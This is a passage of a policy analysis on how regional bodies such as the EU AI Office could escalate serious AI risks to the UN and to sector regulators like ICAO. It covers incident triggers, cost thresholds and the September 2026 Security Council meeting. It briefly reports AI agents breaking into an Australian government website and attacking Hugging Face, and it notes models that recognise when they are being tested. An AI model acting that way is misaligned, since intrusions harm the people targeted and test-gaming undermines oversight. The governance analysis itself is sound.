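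Other thresholds are hard to test. Under the AI Act, an incident can be serious because it infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A court might need months to decide whether an incident did so, but a developer has only days. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident occurs. For an AI system that decides benefit claims, regulators could use the number of people wrongly refused. A number is quicker to check than a legal standard, but it can miss serious violations that affect few people, so it should supplement the legal test, not replace it.

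The last fault, and the hardest to repair, is that a trigger designed for events handles continuing harms badly. These harms affect many people without any event that marks their start. Gomez and Machado give the examples of non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm from conversations with AI. If reports of deepfakes arrive every week, a 60-day search for related incidents will always find some, so assessors must either escalate permanently or ignore the pattern. Gomez and Machado want regulators to define an acceptable baseline and then decide what rate or size of change should trigger escalation.

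A baseline would catch a sudden rise, but it could also make a high level of harm seem normal. If a country records 5,000 cases a month for three years, the rate of change is zero and the trigger never fires. A regional body could avoid this by also holding scheduled reviews of whether the level itself has become unacceptable. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to assess their systemic risks every year. Gomez and colleagues consider this too slow for spotting clusters of incidents in real time, but a yearly review would suit a harm with no sudden onset.

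### How health and finance set their triggers

Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, governments notify some diseases automatically. According to Gomez and colleagues, the list consists of smallpox, wild-type polio, new subtypes of influenza in humans and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). One case is enough, however mild. For everything else, officials use four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations:

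1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It does not have to show that the event is an international emergency, because the WHO's director-general decides that later, with advice from a committee of experts. A government can therefore notify early without committing the WHO to declaring one.

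The list suits known dangers, while the questions are better for new ones. An AI version could use Gomez and colleagues' immediate triggers as its list, although a laboratory can confirm smallpox more reliably than an assessor can recognise "expert-level" help. The questions would need rewording. In the power-grid example, all four answers would be yes before anyone had been harmed, because the impact could be serious, the capability is unusual, attackers could use it across borders and other regions might ban the model. The health regulations allow for this by defining an event to include an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. Their weakness is that governments answer the questions about themselves, and a government that fears trade restrictions has a reason to answer no.

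Finance relies more on numbers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major incidents in their information and communication technology (ICT) to their supervisors. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and also crosses at least two of a set of thresholds. A malicious break-in that could lead to data loss counts without them. The thresholds include:

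- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- an impact in two or more EU member states;
- costs of more than €100,000.

A bank can check most of these from its own records on the day of the incident. An effect in two countries is not enough alone, which avoids the problem with the tax chatbot. DORA also makes firms add up recurring incidents that share a root cause over six months. Three failures of the same software that cost €40,000 each would together cross the cost threshold, though none would alone. The figures would be far too low for a report to the UN, since they are meant for firms reporting to their supervisors. But requiring two conditions and adding up related events could work at a higher level.

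### What a false alarm is worth

How low the trigger for escalation should be depends on the harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of C, timely escalation averts a loss of L if the danger is real, and the danger is real with probability p. Escalation then has an expected benefit of p × L and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger than the loss, which means when p exceeds C/(C + L).

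As an illustration with invented figures, let C be 2 and L be 100. The threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. An official who thinks a warning is 95% likely to be mistaken should still escalate it, because the remaining 5% chance that it is correct is above the threshold. Waiting for confirmed harm is therefore a bad rule when the possible loss is large.

An alert takes less effort than a full escalation, so officials can send one at a lower probability of harm. Suppose that a false alert causes a loss of 0.2, equivalent to a few hours of officials' time, and that a correct one averts 40 of the 100 because some recipients will act on it. The threshold falls to 0.2/40.2, or about 0.5%. Full escalation should also become rarer when alerts are available. At a probability of 2.5%, the expected gain is about 0.55 from escalation and about 0.8 from an alert. Escalation becomes the better choice only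 above about 2.9%.

These results depend on recipients taking alerts seriously. If an alert averted only 5 of the 100, its threshold would be about 3.8%, higher than the 2% for escalation without an alert tier. Repeated false alarms would also raise C by making the next warning less credible. With C at 10, the threshold for escalation is about 9%.

The probability of an AI risk is usually unknown. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident by listing the ways parts may fail and assigning a probability to each, but a general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings, where nobody can list all the failures in advance. Records of past incidents are patchy and often do not show what the AI contributed. As attackers come to use AI routinely, attacks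 without AI will also become harder to find for comparison.

The formula can still help, because an official needs to know only whether the probability is above the threshold. If the threshold is 2% and experts' estimates range from 5% to 30%, all of them support escalation. If the estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, some fall below the threshold and others above it. The regional body could then send an alert that asks for information and decide again when the replies arrive. It could also make certain findings trigger escalation automatically, as the health regulations do for smallpox, so that nobody has to estimate a probability under pressure. Always acting on the worst estimate would be less sensible. If someone claimed that the loss would be 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.02%, and almost any frightening story would qualify for escalation.

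### Capability thresholds as triggers

A regional body may find a danger before any incident has occurred. The eight gates are poorly suited to this, because they start from an incident. The power-grid model might reach the last gate, where the flowchart mentions serious hazards, but the detailed question there is about an incident that was narrowly averted. At most, the model could lead to an alert.

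A capability threshold avoids the problem because it triggers a duty when a model reaches a certain level of ability, whether or not the model has harmed anyone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) traces growing interest in the idea to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and political leaders have since called for states to convene when models reach such thresholds. At Seoul, 16 developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks with their own thresholds. SB 53 makes this partly compulsory by requiring large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Neither duty depends on an incident, but each developer sets its own thresholds.

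Training computation is the simplest threshold to check. The AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations, and SB 53 covers models above 10^26. These figures help regulators decide which companies to supervise, but they would make poor triggers for escalation because they would flag every large model, including harmless ones.

Thresholds based on dangerous capabilities are more relevant, but Jackson and colleagues find most of them too vague to enforce consistently. Companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model gives someone making a biological weapon, and two honest assessors could disagree about what is meaningful. Standard tests are also flawed, because models may reach the maximum score, recognise that they are being tested or do well for reasons unrelated to the danger. Even a sound test shows only that a capability exists, and the resulting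 harm depends on who wants to use it and how well the targets defend themselves.

Some researchers therefore want to define thresholds as probabilities of harm. One method that Jackson and colleagues review breaks a cyberattack into steps. Experts use a model's test scores to estimate how much it would improve an attacker's chance at each step, and a simulation combines the estimates into a range of expected damage. Another method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to estimate whether the overall risk has crossed a set limit. Either method could supply p in the cost calculation. But both rely on expert estimates in a field with little historical data, and a standard Bayesian network cannot represent feedback, such as defenders improving their systems after an attack. For now, these methods are better at showing where experts disagree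 than at producing a figure the UN could act on.

Someone also has to measure whether a model reaches the threshold. Developers know their models best and can test them before release, but they have an interest in finding that a model falls just short. The AI Office has the legal power but too few specialists. The British AI Security Institute has the experience, and Jackson and colleagues cite its simulated networks for cyberattacks as a move towards more realistic testing. However, rival governments may not accept the findings of a institute run by another government.

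A workable arrangement would use all three. Developers would test against a published threshold and report when a model came close to it. The AI Office or an independent institute would repeat the test. The Office could notify other bodies after the first credible result, but wait for the repeat before referring the matter for a decision. The threshold would need regular revision. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on discussions among experts, recommends using evidence from incidents to refine and enforce "red lines", the limits that AI should never cross. If a model well below the threshold helped to cause a blackout, the Office would have to lower the threshold and retest the models that had passed.

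## Routes into the United Nations

EU officials can write to the UN about a risk that has met its trigger, but the UN does not have to act on the letter. Under the UN Charter, only states, the General Assembly and the Secretary-General can bring a matter before the Security Council. No UN body has a standing procedure for AI risks, so a government that wanted to raise the power-grid model would have to use rules written for wars and disputes between states.

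| Recipient | Who may bring a matter | What it can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Mainly UN member states and the Secretary-General | Discuss it, recommend a settlement, impose binding duties or sanctions | Can meet within a day or two, but may never reach a decision |
| General Assembly | Any UN member state | Debate it, make recommendations, set up new bodies | A week or more for an urgent item, usually months |
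| Secretary-General | Anyone can write to the office | Alert the Security Council, mediate, speak in public | The same day, if he or she chooses |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Nobody has a right to | Summarise research in reports and briefs | Weeks or months for a brief, a year for a report |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and other participants can raise topics | Exchange views | Once a year |

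### Finding a state to sponsor the matter

Under the UN Charter, only states can be members, so the EU, the African Union and ASEAN usually need a member state to raise a matter for them. Article 35 allows any UN member to bring a dispute to the attention of the Security Council or the General Assembly. A member may also raise a situation that might lead to international friction or a dispute, which is a low threshold. In the power-grid example, the Netherlands could write to the Council's president that the model endangers electricity supplies in several countries and that the developer's home government refuses to act. It would not have to show that an attack had taken place.

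The AI Office would therefore have to persuade a government to act as sponsor. France has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so at least one EU state always sits there. Under Article 34 of the Treaty on European Union, if the EU has agreed a position on a subject on the Council's agenda, any EU states on the Council must ask for the EU's foreign policy chief to be invited to present it. But all 27 governments normally have to agree on such a position, and some may not want a quarrel with Washington over an American company. A single state can go to the Council without a common position, although it would then speak only for itself.

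The sponsor would also decide how to present the case and how hard to press it. The sponsor might have no better evidence than the Commission could send directly, because the AI Act's confidentiality rules bind national authorities too.

The EU can do some things at the UN without a member state as sponsor. In resolution 65/276 of May 2011, the General Assembly gave it more rights than most observers have. It can speak early in debates, circulate papers as Assembly documents, present proposals and reply to criticism. It cannot vote, co-sponsor a draft resolution or nominate candidates, and its proposals go to a vote only if a member state asks. The right to circulate papers is the most useful for escalation, because the EU could use it to send a warning to all 193 member states. That would count as a notification, but the EU would still need a state for a referral.

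These rights do not apply in the Security Council, where an EU representative speaks by invitation. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure allows it to invite people who can supply information. According to the United Nations, António Costa, the President of the European Council, spoke under this rule in the Council's September 2025 debate on AI. The Council could invite an evaluator from the AI Office under the same rule, and its members could then question someone who had tested the model.

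Articles 52 to 54 of the Charter deal with "regional arrangements or agencies" for keeping the peace. The Charter does not define these bodies. The African Union is generally accepted as one, while the EU's status is debated. Article 52 tells states to try to settle local disputes regionally before taking them to the Council. A dispute with a government on another continent is hardly local, and Article 52 leaves the rights in Article 35 intact, so a sponsor would not have to wait until the AI Office had used all its powers. Article 53 forbids regional enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. It was written to address coercion against states, so it should not stop the Commission from barring a product from the EU market.

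Article 54 is the closest thing in the UN Charter to a duty to notify. It requires that the Security Council be kept fully informed of what regional bodies do, or plan to do, to maintain international peace and security. Testing a commercial model would not normally count as such activity. A joint European response to AI attacks on power grids might, but the duty would cover only the EU's own activities, and the Council would not have to reply.

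### What the veto can block

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, nine of the Security Council's 15 members must vote for a decision. On procedural matters, any nine are enough. On all other matters, any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a proposal by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

Adopting the Security Council's agenda is a procedural decision, so no permanent member can use its veto to keep a matter off it. In January 2022 Russia objected to a meeting about its troops on the Ukrainian border and forced a vote. Ten members voted to go ahead, Russia and China voted against, three abstained, and the Council held the meeting. The great powers had accepted in a joint statement in 1945 that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute that a state had brought to it.

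The Security Council adopted AI as an agenda item without a vote in December 2024, according to the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows the president declaring the agenda adopted again the following September. Both meetings were about AI in general. A complaint about one company's model would be more likely to provoke an objection from that company's home government, so the sponsor should check that it has nine votes before it writes to the Council.

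If a sponsor cannot find nine votes, a Council member can still host an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session that needs no vote and produces no decision. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists two such meetings on AI, including one that Greece, France and South Korea organised in April 2025. France could host one so that the AI Office could explain its findings to other governments before anyone asked them to act.

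The veto becomes a problem when the Council tries to go beyond discussion. Under the 1945 statement, even an investigation is open to veto, because it might eventually lead to enforcement. The Council might therefore debate whether the power-grid model was dangerous but be unable to order anyone to examine it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but permanent members have seldom done so, and the rule does not cover sanctions.

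If no permanent member uses its veto, the Security Council can do more than any other UN body, because it can declare a threat to the peace and impose measures that all member states must carry out. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every state to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require states to control AI models that give expert help with such weapons. The Council has adopted no such resolution for AI, and the developer's home state could block one if it held a veto.

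A vetoed matter can move to the General Assembly. Since April 2022 the Assembly's president has had to call a debate within ten working days of any veto. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly can also meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours if the Council is deadlocked over a threat to the peace. No state has a veto in the Assembly. It cannot compel governments to act, but it could recommend that they close their markets to the power-grid model, which is much of what the AI Office would want from them. It can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, for example on whether a state must prevent companies on its territory from endangering other countries. The court usually takes more than a year to answer.

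### The Secretary-General

Article 99 allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that, in his or her opinion, may threaten international peace and security. The Secretary-General does not need a state's permission, so this route could help if fear of the developer's home government kept every state from sponsoring the matter. The Commission could write directly to the Secretary-General and ask him or her to use the article.

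António Guterres invoked Article 99 over Gaza on 6 December 2023. Two days later, 13 members of the Security Council voted to demand a ceasefire, but the United States vetoed the resolution. Invoking the article got the Council to meet quickly but gave the Secretary-General no way around the veto. Secretaries-General have also used the article sparingly, because they depend on the great powers for money and cooperation.

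Guterres has repeatedly called for global oversight of AI, but his term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor may be more cautious and would also need technical advice before telling the Council that a model threatened the peace. A private letter or a public statement would be easier to obtain than a formal use of Article 99, and either might be enough if the home government was wavering.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

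The permanent members showed how they might respond to a referral when the Council met on AI and international security in September 2026. France convened the meeting as that month's president, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Britain, the United States and South Korea had convened earlier meetings on AI during their presidencies.

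On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told a press conference in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. His government could instead have written to the Council under Article 35.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed cooperation in three areas, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). States would make narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would build systems to assess frontier models and verify commitments. They would also adopt common testing standards and a notification system for AI incidents "significant to global security". In Xinhua's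 account, the proposal does not specify who would receive the notifications or judge which incidents were significant enough.

The other speakers from outside government also wanted better reporting. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and a common reporting mechanism. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about new threats. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, suggested requiring developers to share full records of what their agents had done. These records would be more useful to an investigator than a short notice, but they could also expose trade secrets and weaknesses that attackers might exploit.

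Governments disagreed about how much authority an international body should have. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms, stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation. An emergency mechanism could be well suited to handling risks that a regional body escalates, although it is unclear from his reported remarks whether the UN would run it.

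France took the most ambitious position. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report from the meeting, 尚 and 谭 (2026) write that Barrot urged states to make rules together within the UN and establish a global mechanism for governing AI. France also argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, notes that this reasoning would bring AI within the Council's remit. The reasoning would cover the power-grid model but probably not a biased credit model, however many people it harmed.

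Britain agreed that governments could not leave safety to the companies, but looked mainly to other forums. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband called for rigorous testing, more openness from developers and stronger defences against attacks. He said that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and work towards a single set of global principles and standards. He did not propose a new UN body or new powers for the Security Council.

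The United States objected to global oversight itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Council and similar bodies should share good practice and help countries build their own expertise, not set up a "global regulatory scheme". He argued that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. 尚 and 谭 report a related objection from Russia, whose deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at national level and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus.

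Kratsios has a point about expertise, since most governments could not evaluate a frontier model today. But this is also a reason to share findings, because a country without its own testers has to learn about dangerous models from others. Washington has not rejected all international reporting. Before Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September, the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The Center on International Cooperation later described the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents. Washington might therefore consider a notification from a regional body, but it would probably veto a referral that asked the Council to impose duties on American developers.

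### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created two AI bodies in which nobody has a veto, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI and grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024.

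The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects in an annual report that is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They published a preliminary report in July 2026. Between reports they can issue shorter thematic briefs, which go through less scientific review, and they have already used one to describe the attack on Hugging Face. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts this pace with that of the UN's climate panel, which takes six or seven years to complete each round of assessments.

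The Panel cannot accept a referral. It has no power to demand documents, order a test or tell a developer what to do, and governments deliberately limited their own influence over it. Tony Oweke, who wrote the analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, had earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He says the bloc wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the Panel, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. The richer countries prevailed, which protects the experts from pressure but also means the AI Office cannot require them to examine a case.

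A regional body could still send the Panel's experts a notification. The resolution left the Panel's working methods vague, and Oweke points out that, unlike the climate panel, it has no plenary of member states to set them. The experts may therefore have room to invite evidence from regional bodies and decide for themselves what to publish. They would need to handle that evidence carefully, because four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies. An expert should not see a regulator's file on their own employer or on a rival. A summary that left out confidential information would avoid most of this problem, and the Panel could consider it alongside other research and explain the danger to governments that have no specialists.

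The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to govern AI. The first took place in Geneva, and its co-chairs published a summary in September 2026. The Dialogue has no authority over states or companies, so it cannot accept a referral. An official from the AI Office could describe a risk there, but might have to wait eleven months for the next meeting.

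The second Global Dialogue on AI will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must present its findings at every Dialogue, and that the co-chairs must now also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for the international governance of AI. These will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

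That timetable gives EU governments a chance to improve the route before they need it. They could ask for the common understandings to include a shared definition of a serious AI incident and a UN office to which regional bodies can send warnings. The Assembly could then take up both proposals at the September review. Agreement is far from certain. The first co-chairs reported that governments still differed over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", and a text that needs everyone's consent may be too general to specify whom an official should contact.

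### The leaders' call for a new institution

Some governments want to build a new body. On 21 September 2026, two days before the Council met, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories that day and remained open to others. The signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, together with Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. None of the Security Council's five permanent members had signed.

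The statement asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and become more transparent, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks them to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

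For a regional body, the power to convene would be the most important change. Today the AI Office needs a government willing to offend the developer's home state by asking for a meeting. Under the proposal, the institution would call one automatically if a test showed that the power-grid model had crossed an agreed threshold, even if no government dared to ask. But the statement gives regional organisations a role only in standards, reporting and access to expertise. It presents the new institution as a body for UN member states and does not specify whether a finding by the AI Office could trigger a meeting.

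The statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). Governments would also have to decide who measures a model's capabilities and what happens at the meeting. If states could only exchange views there, the power-grid model would stay online.

The case for a new institution rests on gaps in the existing bodies. The Panel has specialists but lacks the Council's authority, the Council has no specialists who can test a model, and neither has a secure procedure for receiving a regulator's confidential evidence. A permanent institution could employ evaluators, sign confidentiality agreements with bodies such as the AI Office and keep records of earlier cases. It could also help countries without a strong regional regulator. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that existing frameworks have limited scope or exclusive membership,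 or lack enforcement, and that the UN is well placed to coordinate because every country has a say there.

Opponents can first argue that an institution without US support might have no access to many of the most advanced models. Companies could offer access voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do for outside evaluators, but they could withdraw the offer, and the US government could discourage them from making it. The institution might then verify cooperative developers' models but know little about other models.

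Negotiations could also outlast the models they were meant to control. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of the telegram and now applies them to threats that emerge "at the speed of algorithms". The International Atomic Energy Agency, which AI proposals often use as a template, began work in 1957, almost four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. A new UN body would also compete with existing ones. Oweke describes UN agencies whose AI mandates often clash. Shrinking donor funds give them a reason to compete, and they lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at other agencies' expense. Adding another agency could make it harder to know where to send a warning.

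The institution could also be built around the wrong problem. Oweke argues that for most countries the effects of AI will depend more on how people use it than on what a model can do in a laboratory. His examples include cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients with darker skin because their training data came from rich countries. Such a system may never cross a capability threshold, however many people it harms. If the institution convened states only over frontier models, it would miss these ongoing harms, and many governments in the Global South might see little reason to pay for it.

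The objections are stronger against a global regulator than against a small office that receives warnings and calls meetings. The General Assembly could create such an office by resolution, as it created the Panel, and no permanent member could veto it. The Assembly could also allow regional organisations to submit warnings in their own name, without a sponsor. Verification would be harder to establish because inspectors need access to a developer's models and computers, and an Assembly vote would not secure that access if the developer's home government refused to cooperate.

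## Routes to sector regulators

A regional body could avoid some of the UN's political obstacles by referring a risk to the organisation that governs the affected field. It would not have to persuade the Security Council, for example, that the risk threatens international peace. If a faulty AI system endangers aircraft, the regional body could go to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, which has experts who can judge how serious the fault is and contacts in each of its 193 member states.

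Existing safety duties also apply to AI. An airline must keep its aircraft safe whether a danger comes from a cracked part or from software, so ICAO can respond without a treaty on AI. The United Nations white paper called sector-specific guidance "key" because industries differ in their requirements and priorities. Governments that reject a global AI regulator may find this route easier to accept, since they already belong to most sector bodies. However, they can leave these bodies, as the United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026.

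The main argument against the sector route is that these bodies deal with how an industry uses a model and have no authority over the model itself. ICAO's members could stop their airlines from using a faulty model, but hospitals and ports could keep using it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that future models are likely to help people with tasks as different as creating new pathogens and automating cyberattacks.

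Each regulator also sees only part of the problem. Suppose a model makes the same error four times in aviation, three times in shipping and five times in hospitals. Each regulator might dismiss its few cases as isolated, although the twelve together would point to a fault in the model. The AI Office would therefore have to keep track of the whole problem even after referring parts of it to sector regulators. The sector route works best when both the harm and the means of stopping it lie in one field.

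### Where each kind of risk could go

No sector body has a procedure written for warnings from a regional AI body. The entries below describe rules and contacts that governments set up for other purposes.

| Field and recipient | Who may report | What it can do | Standing of a regional body | AI work, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: ICAO | States; the EU's aviation agency can share evidence | Set standards, audit states, publish safety concerns | The EU has a cooperation agreement but is not a member | Plans for an AI task force |
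| Shipping: International Maritime Organization (IMO) | States | Set rules for ships and audit states, but not detain ships | The European Commission is an observer | Timetable for a voluntary code on autonomous ships |
| Disease: WHO | States; the WHO can also use other sources | Ask states to verify events, declare an emergency, recommend measures | Can supply information, but formal notification is for states | Upgrade of its AI-assisted system for detecting outbreaks |
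| Chemical weapons: Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | States | Inspect sites, investigate alleged use, take grave cases to the UN | The EU is not a party and cannot request an inspection | Expert working group on AI |
| Biological weapons: the Biological Weapons Convention | States, by complaint to the Security Council | The convention has no inspectors; the Council may investigate | The EU is not a party | US proposal to verify compliance with the help of AI |
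| Nuclear facilities: International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States and Euratom | Inspect nuclear material, relay accident warnings, report breaches | Euratom has its own agreements with the agency | Symposium on AI and nuclear energy |
| Telecommunications: International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | States | Set technical standards, coordinate radio frequencies | The Commission takes part without a vote | AI standards and a yearly AI summit |
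| State-linked cyber incidents: UN directory of national contact points | States | Put officials in touch; it has no investigators | For states only | Discussion of AI threats in the UN's 2025 cyber talks |
| Finance: Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Member authorities | Monitor risks and make recommendations | The Commission and the European Central Bank are members | Recommended practices for firms that adopt AI |

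In most of these fields only a state can start a formal procedure, so the AI Office would again need a government to act for it. Finance is the clearest exception, because the Commission itself has a seat on the FSB.

The power-grid model has no obvious place in the table, since no global body regulates electricity networks. The IAEA could warn operators of nuclear plants, and states could alert one another through the cyber directory, but neither measure could deal with the danger to the grid as a whole.

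### How the EU's aviation agency works with ICAO

Aviation has one of the most developed links between a regional and a global regulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and inspects national aviation authorities. It is a regional safety oversight organisation, a body to which several states delegate safety work. States in East Africa, the eastern Caribbean and the Pacific have set up smaller ones.

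A memorandum of cooperation between the EU and ICAO provides the framework. Under the draft safety annex in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 16 June 2011* (2011), both sides would exchange safety data, open relevant databases to each other and keep sensitive information confidential. ICAO can audit EASA and oversee its inspections of national authorities. The two sides also agree to work together to improve compliance with ICAO's standards in the EU "and in other States", through site visits, dialogue and technical help. EASA would therefore have an agreed way to raise a problem outside its own region.

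According to EASA's *Cooperation with the International Civil Aviation Organisation (ICAO)*, the two organisations coordinate their audits under a working arrangement. While inspecting a European state, EASA may collect evidence that ICAO needs to close its own findings. EASA's staff also train as ICAO auditors, and its experts sit on about 50 ICAO panels and working groups. EASA has a liaison office in Montréal, where ICAO is based.

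This contact gives EASA some influence over which states ICAO audits first. ICAO (2025) reported that its regular exchanges with EASA, the Commission and the United States about its monitoring help it to set these priorities. EASA can therefore raise concerns about a state without formally accusing it, but ICAO decides what to do about them.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* stresses that a state delegating to a regional body keeps ultimate responsibility for safety and still needs enough staff to work with that body. Many regional organisations have less money and weaker legal foundations than EASA. An ICAO paper for the 2025 Assembly urged these organisations' members to give them sustainable funding and an adequate legal basis. A regional AI body in Africa or Southeast Asia would need both before a global regulator could rely on its findings.

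ICAO also tried to bring many organisations into one information-sharing system. After meetings in October 2022 and June 2023, participants raised legal and technical difficulties and agreed to keep their bilateral arrangements. The AI Office might likewise make faster progress by negotiating with one agency at a time.

The confidentiality agreement is the most useful thing for the AI Office to copy. The memorandum with ICAO is a precedent for the agreement the Commission would need before it could safely send a developer's secrets to a UN agency. The AI Office could not simply use the existing agreement, because it concerns aviation and the draft annex leaves each side's own rules on sharing information in force. For the Commission, those rules would include the AI Act.

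### What ICAO does about a significant safety concern

ICAO has a special procedure for the most serious failures of government oversight, which it calls significant safety concerns. It defines these as cases in which a state lets the holder of an approval operate below minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. The holder may be an airline, an airport or an air traffic control provider, but ICAO audits the government that supervises it.

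Singh, in *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, sets out the procedure, which the ICAO Council approved in 2006:

1. An audit team finds evidence of a concern and tells the state at once. ICAO can also find one through its continuous monitoring, without a visit.
2. An ICAO committee confirms or dismisses the concern within 15 days.
3. If the committee confirms it, the state has 15 days to reply with evidence of what it has done.
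4. If the reply is not good enough, ICAO informs all its member states.
5. If the concern is still unresolved after 90 days, ICAO publishes it on its website.

In one of Singh's examples, a state had not calibrated the navigation aids at two airports since 2019. ICAO recommended that the state suspend their use for international flights until inspectors had checked them.

ICAO cannot enforce such a recommendation, so it relies on publicity and on other governments, which may restrict flights from the state concerned. The results are mixed. ICAO identified eleven concerns between 2022 and 2024, and states resolved five in the same period. The number unresolved rose from three at the end of 2021 to nine at the end of 2024. Those nine were in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe, and one dated from 2018.

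The Russian case shows what can happen when a powerful state objects. In March 2022 Russia allowed its airlines to re-register aircraft leased from foreign companies and keep flying them at home without valid airworthiness certificates. The EU put 21 Russian airlines on its safety blacklist on 11 April, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adds 21 Russian airlines to EU Air Safety List*. It then added I Fly, as the European Commission's *Aviation safety* (2022) reports. ICAO notified its members of a significant safety concern on 15 June, two months after the EU first acted, but this does not establish that the EU's ban prompted ICAO's decision.

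The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) calls the decision political. It notes that ICAO had not visited the country and that Russia scored 80.69% in its last full audit, in 2014–2015. Neither point is strong, because ICAO's procedure allows it to act without a visit, and a good average score seven years earlier does not rule out a serious new fault. Russia had a better argument about the public warning, which flagged the country's entire airworthiness system even though the concern was about aircraft on two countries' registers.

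Public condemnation has also failed to stop interference with satellite navigation. Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief* reports that the ICAO Assembly condemned North Korea and Russia for this interference in 2025, after both had ignored repeated concerns from the ICAO Council.

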